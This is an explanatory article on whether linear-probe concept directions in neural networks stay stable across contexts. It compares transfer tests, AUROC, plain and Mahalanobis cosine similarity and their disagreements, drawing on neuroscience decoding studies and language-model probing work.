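# Transfer accuracy of linear probes as a test of whether a concept direction is stable

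## Linear probes, concept directions and the origin of the transfer test

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal values, or activations, to find out whether they carry information about a concept, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is favourable. The probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, which interpretability researchers often treat as the network's representation of the concept. Some use this direction to detect the concept while a model runs, and others add it to the model's activations to steer the output.

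Both uses assume that a direction found by training a probe in one context (the training context) also holds in another (the target context). There are two common ways to check this, and they often disagree. One is to train a second probe, called the native probe, in the target context and measure the angle between the two probes, usually as a cosine. The other is the transfer test, which applies the first probe, called the transferred probe, unchanged in the target context and measures how well it classifies there.

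### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. The numbers the model computes at each layer are its activations. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

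Most current language models are transformers, and researchers usually probe a transformer's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this activation vector as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream's width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but it is the same at every layer within a model. A probe trained at layer 10 therefore has the right number of weights to run at layer 20, but whether those weights still pick out the concept has to be tested. Elhage and colleagues give some reason to expect that they will, pointing out that information added to the stream stays in its part of the space unless a later layer actively removes it. They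 also saw hints that some components do remove it.

Each token position has its own stream. Attention heads, which are parts of a layer, copy information from one position to another, so a concept that arises at one word may appear in the activations at a later one. A researcher trains a probe on activations from a particular layer, token position and set of texts, and can then change any of the three and test the probe again.

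### Three ways to fit a probe

For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the probe computes the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. The number $b$ sets the threshold. The probe direction is the weight vector $w$ without regard to its length.

The simplest choice of $w$ is the difference of class means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines concept directions this way. Its classic illustration is gender. If the model represents gender linearly, the vector from "queen" to "king" should be roughly parallel to the vector from "woman" to "man".

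Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference and corrects it for noise. It multiplies the class difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how strongly the activations vary, and vary together, among examples of the same class:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely get less weight. Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ without computing the means. It turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ step by step to make the correct training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Much of the neuroscience below uses a related method, the linear support vector machine, which places the boundary to leave the widest margin between the classes.

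These methods can return quite different directions from identical data. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, and the within-class variance is 4 in the first and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The difference of means is (2, 2). Linear discriminant analysis gives (0.5, 2), which is 31 degrees away. If the variance were the same in both dimensions, the two methods would give the same direction. So it is worth checking that the same method produced both probes before interpreting the angle between them.

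### Plain cosine and AUROC

The cosine between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|}$$

The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, and opposite ones have a cosine of −1. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.016 in size, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance. Plain cosine counts every dimension equally, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis cosine, a variant that weights dimensions by how the target data vary.

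A transfer test needs a measure of how well the probe's scores separate the classes. One such measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive example has the higher score in seven of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

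Adding 10 to all six scores does not change the AUROC, but a probe that kept its old threshold would then classify every example as positive and get half of them wrong. Such shifts are common when a probe is applied in a new context. Reversing the sign of the scores changes the AUROC from 7/9 to 2/9. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe still separates the classes but ranks them in the wrong order.

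### Decoders of brain activity, moved through time

The transfer test came to language models from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had long trained classifiers, which they call decoders, to tell from brain recordings what a person or animal was seeing or doing. Training a new decoder at each moment shows when the information is present, but not whether the brain holds it in the same form throughout. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, proposed training a decoder at each moment and testing it at every other, which they called the temporal generalization method.

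Before King and Dehaene, Stokes and colleagues had trained classifiers on 50-millisecond windows of monkey recordings and tested them on other windows, in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* (2013). *The neural decoding toolbox*, from the same year, offers a ready-made plot of the result, called a "temporal cross-training matrix". King and Dehaene added a general guide to reading such plots.

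The results fill a square table with training time down the side and testing time along the top, the first example of what this text calls a transfer matrix. The diagonal holds the native decoders, which are trained and tested at the same moment, and the other cells hold the transferred ones. If good scores appear only in a narrow band along the diagonal, the information is present throughout but its code keeps changing, as when activity passes down a chain of brain areas. If good scores fill the square, a decoder trained at any moment in the period works at any other, so the code is stable. King and Dehaene simulated both cases, along with a third in which one code vanishes and later returns, and found that the three could not be distinguished by their diagonal scores alone.

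King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) found both shapes in an experiment reported in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*. They played sequences of five sounds to nine volunteers and recorded their brains' magnetic fields with 306 sensors. Some sequences ended with a local surprise, a fifth sound unlike the first four. Others were surprising only as a whole, because most sequences in the same block followed a different pattern.

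Native decoders could detect the local surprise for about 400 milliseconds, with a peak AUROC of 0.70. But a decoder trained at a single moment worked for only about 100 milliseconds on average and matched the native decoders for only about 50, which produced the diagonal band in the matrix. For the surprising sequences, the peak was no higher (an AUROC of 0.66 at 350 milliseconds, for instance), but the matrix was close to a filled square that lasted several hundred milliseconds. Native performance alone would not have shown this difference.

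Two further patterns from this literature matter for language models. First, some off-diagonal scores fall clearly below chance. King and Dehaene describe work by Carlson and colleagues in which a decoder of a picture's position, trained when the picture appeared, gave reversed answers when the picture disappeared. Second, the matrix can be asymmetric. A decoder trained on clean data and tested on noisy data tends to do better than one trained on noisy data and tested on clean data. A negative cosine between two directions can show the reversal, but a cosine cannot show the asymmetry because it is the same in either order.

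Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied the matrix to an LSTM language model, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They studied how the network stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural until the verb arrives, when a distracting noun of the other number comes in between. A single classifier trained on all word positions did well at the subject and the verb but worse between them. The network must still have kept the information in some form, because it usually got the verb right.

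Giulianelli and colleagues trained one classifier per position and tested each at all the others. In sentences that the network handled correctly, classifiers trained at positions between the subject and the verb worked on one another's data, while those trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. They concluded that the network stores grammatical number in at least two forms, a short-lived one around the subject and a longer-lasting one for the stretch that follows. In sentences that the network got wrong, accuracy dropped below chance after the distracting noun. This fits better with the distractor's number having replaced the subject's than with the loss of information that Giulianelli and colleagues inferred, because a classifier with no information about number should score around 50%.

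### Cross-condition generalization and the parallelism score

While King and Dehaene used moments in time as contexts, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used task conditions and measured both transfer and cosine. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. The rules changed without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the animals had to keep track of a hidden variable, the rule set in force. Four images under two rule sets made eight conditions. The team recorded 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex.

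Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on some conditions and tested on the rest, averaged over all ways of choosing the held-out conditions. For the hidden rule set, for example, the classifier is trained on three of the four conditions under each rule set and tested on the remaining one from each. Ordinary held-out testing is much easier to pass because the training and test data both include trials from every condition.

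To compute the parallelism score, which needs no classifier, one matches each condition on one side of the distinction with a condition on the other and takes the vector between their mean activities. Eight conditions give four such vectors, and the score is the average cosine over the six pairs they form. Since nobody knows beforehand which conditions belong together, one tries all 24 ways of matching them and keeps the highest score.

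Ordinary decoding could not show which distinctions mattered, because nearly all of the 35 ways to split eight conditions into two equal groups were decodable, including ones that meant nothing to the task. Just after an image appeared, a classifier could decode the rule set from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, while CCGP there was at chance. CCGP identifies the distinctions that carry over to other conditions, and the parallelism score gives a geometric reason why they do. The two measures mostly agreed, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that parallel vectors do not guarantee transfer. The two groups may lie much closer together in the test conditions than in the training ones. The shape of the noise, which the parallelism score ignores, may also turn the classifier's weights away from the line between the means.

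They also report that CCGP for the rule set fell when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in the other two areas, whereas ordinary decoding did not change significantly. But the average drops in ordinary decoding were not much smaller, at 0.05 to 0.07, and they missed significance largely because those estimates were noisier. The difference is therefore not good evidence that transfer tracks something the animal uses.

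Yang and colleagues put the link between the two measures into a formula. Take a difference-of-means probe from one context, move it to another, and reset its threshold to the midpoint between the target classes. If its scores there are roughly normally distributed, its error rate is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $u$ is the class difference in the target context, $\sigma$ is the spread of the probe's scores within a class, $\alpha$ is the cosine between the two class differences, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\|u\|/2\sigma$ equal to 2, a cosine of 1 gives 2% errors, a cosine of 0.5 gives 16%, and a cosine of 0 gives 50%. At −0.5 the probe is wrong 84% of the time.

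Brains seem to use partly aligned directions. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) recorded from five reward-related brain regions in monkeys choosing between a gamble on the left and one on the right. The directions for left value and right value were less aligned than noise alone could explain in all five regions, but still more aligned than expected by chance in four. The researchers argue that this partial alignment is a compromise in which the separation keeps track of which value belongs to which side, and the overlap lets a rule learned on one side carry over to the other.

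The clearest case of a reversed code comes from people. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who chased fleeing prey across a screen with a joystick. When there were two prey, the patient pursued one and left the other. The team trained a decoder to tell whether the patient's own avatar was on the left or the right of the screen, then applied it to the activity associated with each prey's position. They repeated this with decoders trained on the pursued prey and on the patient's gaze. The scores are plain accuracies, with chance at 0.5:

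| Decoder trained on | Tested on own avatar | Tested on pursued prey | Tested on other prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own avatar | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Pursued prey | – | – | 0.26 |
| Gaze | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The accuracy of 0.32 is as informative as the 0.73, because both lay far outside the range that shuffled labels produced. Swapping the decoder's two answers would raise its accuracy on the unpursued prey from 0.32 to 0.68. The hippocampus encodes that animal's position along a similar axis, but with left and right exchanged. The only failure to transfer in the table is the 0.44, which Chericoni and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

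## What a stable direction means and how transfer is scored

Researchers may mean three different things when they call a concept direction stable across two contexts. The first is that the vector is the same, so that probes trained separately in the two contexts point the same way. The cosine similarity between the probes gives evidence about this. The second is that the same readout works, so that one probe separates positive from negative examples in both contexts. A transfer test gives evidence about this. The third is that the direction has the same role in the model's computation, so that pushing activations along it changes the output in the same way in both contexts. Testing this requires intervening on the model.

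Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace a similar split to Park and colleagues, who showed that the three claims coincide if one measures angles with a suitable inner product. That result covers only a model's final layer, but most probing happens in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues treat "a probe can decode this feature" and "the model uses this feature" as logically separate claims, and say each holds only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

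### Vector, readout and role

Calling two vectors "the same" needs care, because a class difference and a probe's weights change differently when the coordinates of the space change, though both are lists of $d$ numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point this out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose a later layer holds the same information as an earlier one, but with the first dimension stretched to twice its size. A class difference of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores as before. The two vectors are parallel in the earlier layer but 37 degrees apart in the later one.

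The old probe performs almost as well after the stretch. With a noise variance of 1 in each dimension at the earlier layer, its AUROC is 0.84 there and 0.83 at the later layer, even though a native probe at the later layer would point 18 degrees away from it. So a probe can transfer well even when the direction has changed. Yao and colleagues conclude that comparing directions across layers requires an explicit map between the layers. They also show that angles are meaningless for the query and key vectors inside an attention head, because one can rescale those vectors without changing what the model computes. The residual stream does not have this particular problem.

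Bernardi and colleagues warned that a shared class difference does not guarantee a shared readout. A shared readout also does not prove that the underlying code is the same. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* illustrates this with the primary visual cortex. The researchers trained a decoder to tell where a striped pattern appeared, using stripes of a single orientation, and tested it on other orientations. Neuroscientists usually take success in such a test as evidence that an area encodes position independently of orientation. That conclusion would be a false positive here, because cells in the primary visual cortex respond to particular orientations at particular places.

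The role is the hardest of the three to infer from a transfer score, because the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions running from a discriminant-style probe to the plain class difference. They used each direction to classify and to steer, adjusting the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the class difference than the best probing direction was.

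*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) attributes this to probes putting weight on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later computation. When the researchers confined probes to directions with a large downstream effect, median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a starker case in a Llama model facing conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the classes scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separately trained probes scored above 0.65 in six of eight cases.

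Even when a direction transfers across many contexts, this does not show that steering along it will work as intended. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a general truth direction that classifies statements in every domain tested, with accuracies from 0.85 to 1.00. Steering a smaller model along such a direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while most directions specific to one domain slightly increased it. The test questions were all factual, which may have favoured the domain-specific directions.

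### Shifts, thresholds and centring

Even for the readout alone, the conclusion depends on the metric. Suppose a probe's scores average −1 for negative examples and +1 for positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Its signal-to-noise ratio $r$, the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation, is 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the classes are equally common and the threshold is 0, the accuracy is $\Phi(r/2)$, or 0.84, and the AUROC is $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.92.

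Now a change of context, such as a different prompt format, adds 3 to every score. The class means move to 2 and 4, and almost all the scores are above the threshold. The probe classifies nearly all the positives correctly but misclassifies 98% of the negatives, so its accuracy is 0.51. The direction has not changed, and the classes are as far apart along it as before.

| How one scores the probe | Before the shift | After the shift |
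|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, old threshold | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, refitted threshold | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy, activations centred per context | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

King and Dehaene recommend AUROC for transfer tests for this reason, and it is the better measure of whether the direction is stable. But if the probe is used as a monitor in the new context, with no labelled examples to reset the threshold, its accuracy is still 0.51.

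Centring means subtracting a context's average activation from every example in it. It needs no labels, but it assumes the mix of classes stays the same across contexts. If 80% of the target examples are positive, their average score is 3.6 instead of 3, and centring puts the threshold too high. Accuracy is then 0.71, lower than the 0.80 from answering "yes" every time.

Subtracting one average from a whole context doesn't change the AUROC, but subtracting a separate average for each question can. Suppose the true and false answers to one question score 5 and 4, and those to another score 2 and 1. The AUROC is 0.75, because the second question's true answer scores below the first question's false one. After centring by question, both true answers score 0.5 and both false ones score −0.5, so the AUROC is 1.

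*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) tested this kind of centring in a comparison of eight probe methods across 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, with about 1,500 probes and 25,000 evaluations. Two of the methods had group-centred versions, which subtract the mean activation of all the answers to a question before fitting the probe. Centring clearly helped the method based on principal components. That method finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels, so without centring it would tend to pick up differences between questions. Centring made less difference to logistic regression, because it uses labels.

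For most datasets, the comparison also avoided thresholds by checking whether the correct answer to a question scored higher than the incorrect one. Two datasets did not group answers by question, so the author picked the best threshold from the ROC curve. This scoring is generous because a threshold chosen on the test scores can never do worse than giving the same answer every time. A reversed probe would therefore not show up in the resulting accuracy.

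The scale of the scores can change as well as their average. A change in scale matters little for a yes-or-no concept but a great deal when the probe predicts a quantity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew scenes with four people and two animals in two visual styles, with 10,000 images in each style. They centred a vision model's activations separately for each style, trained probes on one style to predict where each figure stood, and tested them on the other.

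The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. However, the transferred probes' $R^2$ was as low as −58.8. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, so −58.8 means the squared error was about 60 times that of guessing the average. The predictions rose and fell with the true positions but were on the wrong scale. Kutluozen and colleagues used half of the target images to rescale the probe's output, which raised $R^2$ to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

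The trained model's correlation was more than a quarter lower across styles than within one, so the scores do not support the paper's claim that the position directions transfer across styles as cleanly as they exist within one. The model's lead in correlation over an untrained network of the same design did hold steady, at 0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles.

### Comparison with the native probe

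An AUROC of 0.75 is poor for a transferred probe if the native probe reaches 0.99, but very good if the native probe reaches 0.76. Many studies therefore report a relative score. The 2024 comparison used "recovered accuracy", the transferred probe's accuracy divided by that of the best native probe of any method and layer, capped at 100%. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%. The best, a difference-of-means probe trained to recognise the topics of encyclopaedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average.

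This measure does not subtract chance. On a two-way task where the best native probe is 99% accurate, random guessing recovers about 50% of that accuracy. Where the best native probe reaches only 62%, random guessing recovers 81% and passes the 80% threshold. When a reader asked about random probes in the comments, the author replied that they would probably do poorly, which is right for easy datasets but wrong for hard ones. The author gave the native accuracy for only one dataset (99.3%), so it is hard to say how much of the 36% reflects real transfer.

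Sadeghi and Becker subtract chance from both scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5}$$

The ratio is 0 when a transferred probe performs at chance and 1 when it matches the native probe. One study used the ratio for an unusually demanding kind of transfer, from one language model to another through a linear map fitted on neutral text, and found that probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* uses a similar ratio to compare brain regions, some of which are easier to decode than others.

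No scoring formula can make a transfer test reliable when the native probe is weak. If the native AUROC is 0.55 and the transferred one is 0.53, the ratio of their margins above chance is 0.6, but an error of 0.02 in the transferred score could move that ratio anywhere from 0.2 to 1. A low transferred score should mean that the direction has changed, but if the native probe also fails, the target activations may not contain the concept in linear form.

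The researcher may also have chosen the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did encode the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

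A probe trained on plentiful data elsewhere can score higher than the native probe, which may fit noise when there are few labelled target examples. Capping the ratio at 100% hides such cases.

### Why A to B can differ from B to A

Transfer can be good from B to A and poor from A to B even if the direction is identical in both. In the earlier example, the probe's class means were at −1 and +1. If the spread is 1 in context A but 2 in context B, both contexts give the same direction with enough training data. A probe trained in B then gets an AUROC of 0.92 in A, while a probe trained in A gets 0.76 in B, because B is noisier. The native scores are also 0.92 in A and 0.76 in B, so $\rho$ is 1 both ways.

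This agrees with simulations by van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*. They created two sets of artificial brain scans with the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise, each with 32 trials and 900 measurement points. Classifiers trained on the noisy set and tested on the clean one did better than the reverse, by more than ten percentage points when the noise levels differed greatly. In their own simulation, King and Dehaene had found a slight advantage for training on the clean set. Noise in the training data does favor that order because it makes the estimated direction less exact, so it is not safe to assume that one order always does better.

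A second kind of asymmetry remains even after comparison with the native probe. Suppose the classes in context A differ by 2 in the first dimension only, while the second dimension has a spread of 5 for unrelated reasons. In context B the classes differ by 2 in both dimensions, and all other spreads are 1. A discriminant probe trained in A gives the second dimension no weight and scores 0.92 in B. A probe trained in B weights both dimensions equally, so the irrelevant variation in A lowers its score there to 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the native probe.

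Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck simulated a similar arrangement, in which one dataset's informative points were a subset of the other's. Transfer worked better from the dataset with fewer informative points than from the one with more. Eger and colleagues had inferred this arrangement from brain scans after finding that a decoder of number size transferred from digits to dots but not from dots to digits. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck warn that the inference holds only if the two datasets are about equally noisy.

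The fMRI study of task and category averages the two transfer directions, which hides any asymmetry between them. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck suggest reporting both but basing the conclusion on the better one. This gives two opportunities for a positive result by chance, so the significance test should account for that. Averaging would also have hidden the asymmetry in the 2024 comparison. Probes trained on one family of question-and-answer datasets transferred to other datasets better than probes trained on simple factual statements did, but the factual statements were easier to transfer to.

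### Scores below chance

A score well below chance, such as the hippocampal decoder's accuracy of 0.32 or the AUROC of about 0.28 that *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports for one truth probe, means that the ranking is reversed, not that information is lost.

The Othello model shows how a reversal can arise. A probe trained to detect black pieces only on positions where black is about to move will learn to detect "mine". On positions where white is about to move, it should call the white pieces black, because the model's direction stays the same while its relation to the researcher's label reverses.

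Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found evidence of this mechanism in question answering. They trained one group of probes to recognise correct answers on questions where the model gave the correct answer more probability than a wrong one, and a second group on questions where the wrong answer had more. The labels meant the same thing for both groups. In all twelve comparisons on the same new questions, the first group did better than ranking answers by their average log-probability, and the second group did worse. The probes had apparently learned to detect how much probability the model gave an answer. The effect of steering also reversed in one Gemma model, where a vector built to favour correct answers did so when the model already preferred them, but favoured wrong answers when the model preferred those.

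Some summary scores hide reversals. AUROCs of 0.8 on one dataset and 0.2 on another average to 0.5, which looks like no transfer. If the native AUROC is 0.95 and the transferred AUROC is 0.28, $\rho$ is −0.49, but dividing the two without subtracting chance gives 29%, which looks like partial success. Flipping the sign of every probe that scores below 0.5 is not a simple fix, because it takes labelled target examples to know which ones to flip. If one uses the test labels for this, even random probes will score above 0.5 on average.

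## Why cosine similarity and transfer accuracy can disagree

Plain cosine similarity depends only on the two probes' weight vectors. A transferred probe's accuracy also depends on how far apart the classes are in the target context and how much the activations there vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. A short formula combines these quantities and shows when the two tests will disagree, and by how much.

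### The AUROC of a transferred probe

Let $w$ be a probe direction, $\delta$ the class difference in the target context, and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance there, averaged over the two classes. Positive examples then score $w \cdot \delta$ higher than negative ones on average, and the scores within a class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio, written $r$ in the earlier example and $s$ from here on, is

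$$s = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

AUROC is the probability that the score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one is above zero. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, so does this difference. Its mean is $w \cdot \delta$. Because the two examples are independent, their variances add up to $2\,w^\top \Sigma w$. A normal variable is positive with probability $\Phi(\text{mean}/\text{standard deviation})$, so

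$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma w}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The AUROC is 0.5 when $s$ is 0, 0.76 when $s$ is 1, 0.92 when $s$ is 2 and 0.98 when $s$ is 3. It is below 0.5 when $s$ is negative.

This requires the scores, but not the activations, to be normally distributed. The assumption is mild because each score is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) checked it on three language models in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. The skewness of the scores was within 0.5 of a normal distribution's in 73% of cases, and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within 1 in 79%.

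The probe from linear discriminant analysis, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, has the highest $s$ of any linear probe. This maximum, $z = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, is the Fisher distance between the classes and measures how well the best linear probe can do in that context.

### When plain cosine is enough

Suppose the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and no correlations. The ratio then simplifies to

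$$s = \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma} \cos(w, \delta)$$

In this case the native discriminant probe points along $\delta$, so $\cos(w, \delta)$ is also the plain cosine between the transferred probe and the native one. Given $\|\delta\|/\sigma$, this cosine determines the AUROC.

Yang and colleagues point out that their error formula isolates the effect of the cosine by holding the same two conditions fixed, the distance between the target classes and the noise along the transferred probe. But rotating a probe usually changes the noise along it, unless the noise is equal in all directions. Their cosine also compares class differences, so it is less informative about probes from logistic regression or discriminant analysis, whose weights can point in other directions.

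Yang and colleagues also raised the cosine in a real model to see how transfer changed. Their theory predicts that the nonlinear step inside a layer makes class differences from different contexts less parallel, so they removed that step from the block just before the final activations of a small Gemma 4 model. They then tested 18 concepts, each a contrast between two languages illustrated by 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". The cosine rose for all 18 concepts, and transfer accuracy rose or held steady for 17 of them. The two measures moved together, as the formula predicts, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

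### Four examples in two dimensions

In the simplest case, the native probe is (1, 0), the class difference is (2, 0) and the within-class spread along the first axis is 1. This gives the native probe an $s$ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. Each example below changes one or two of these details.

Suppose first that the activations barely vary along the second axis, with a spread of 0.01, and that the transferred probe is (1, 3). Its cosine with the native probe is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees. But the large second weight multiplies something that is almost constant:

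$$s = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.0001}} = 1.999$$

The AUROC is 0.92, the same as for the native probe.

Language models have many directions along which their activations barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates that the activations it studies have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. A probe's weights on the remaining directions have little effect on its scores, so the training data barely constrain them. In that study, the plain cosine between truth probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including one pair where the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.99. It therefore helps to know the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset. If that is also low, a low cosine between probes from different contexts is not evidence that the concept direction has changed.

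A probe can also transfer almost perfectly despite a real rotation if the classes are widely separated, so a near-perfect transfer score on such a dataset is weak evidence that the direction is stable. Suppose the noise is 1 in both directions and the difference between the class means is (6, 0). A probe 60 degrees away from the native one has a cosine of 0.5, so its $s$ is 3 and its AUROC is 0.98. If the classes were only 2 apart, the same rotation would give an $s$ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Comparison with the native probe does not reveal the rotation when the classes are 6 apart, because the native AUROC is almost 1 and the ratio $\rho$ from the previous section is 0.97.

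Two perpendicular probes can do equally well. If the class difference is (2, 2) and the noise is again 1 in both directions, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, yet each has an $s$ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The native probe, (1, 1), combines the two signals and reaches 0.98. This could happen if the concept shows up along both axes in the target context but along a different one of them in each training context. The two probes could then still fail in each other's training contexts, since the probe (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.5 where the class difference is (0, 2).

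The opposite disagreement, a high cosine with poor transfer, needs a noisy direction. Let the spread along the second axis be 20, as it might be if the target texts differ greatly in topic or format, and let the transferred probe be (1, 0.3). It is only 17 degrees from the native probe, with a cosine of 0.96. But its small second weight now brings in a lot of noise:

$$s = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1 + 0.09 \times 400}} = 0.33$$

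The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.59. So a probe can almost completely fail to transfer when the cosine is 0.96, yet transfer without loss when it is 0.32.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting the two probes with the covariance of the target data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_B}}$$

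$\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance over all target examples, ignoring class. If the classes are equally common, it equals the within-class covariance plus $\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$, the variation due to the gap between the class means.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target examples. The covariance of the scores $w_A \cdot x$ and $w_B \cdot x$ is $w_A^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_B$, and the formula divides it by the two standard deviations, which are the square roots in the denominator. The cosine is therefore 1 when both probes give the target examples the same order and relative spacing, even if their weights differ.

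For the probe (1, 3) on the quiet axis, the total covariance has 2 and 0.0001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Mahalanobis cosine with (1, 0) is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2 + 9 \times 0.0001}} = 1.00$$

For (1, 0.3) with the noisy axis, the diagonal entries are 2 and 400, and the result is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2 + 0.09 \times 400}} = 0.23$$

| Example | Plain cosine | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Native AUROC |
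|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight on a quiet axis | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rotation with classes 6 apart | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two perpendicular probes | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 for both | 0.98 |
| Small weight on a noisy axis | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

The Mahalanobis cosine of 0.50 is between the two perpendicular probes, neither of which is the native probe. Each has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.87 with the native probe, (1, 1). Only the cosine with the native probe is directly relevant to transfer.

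Unlike the plain cosine, the Mahalanobis cosine stays the same under the changes of coordinates that Yao, Li and Liu warned about, because the probes' scores don't change. It can also differ depending on which of the two contexts a probe is transferred to. In the earlier example of one-sided transfer, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a plain cosine of 0.71. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.87 in the context where the transferred probe's accuracy was 0.92, and 0.27 in the one where it was 0.61.

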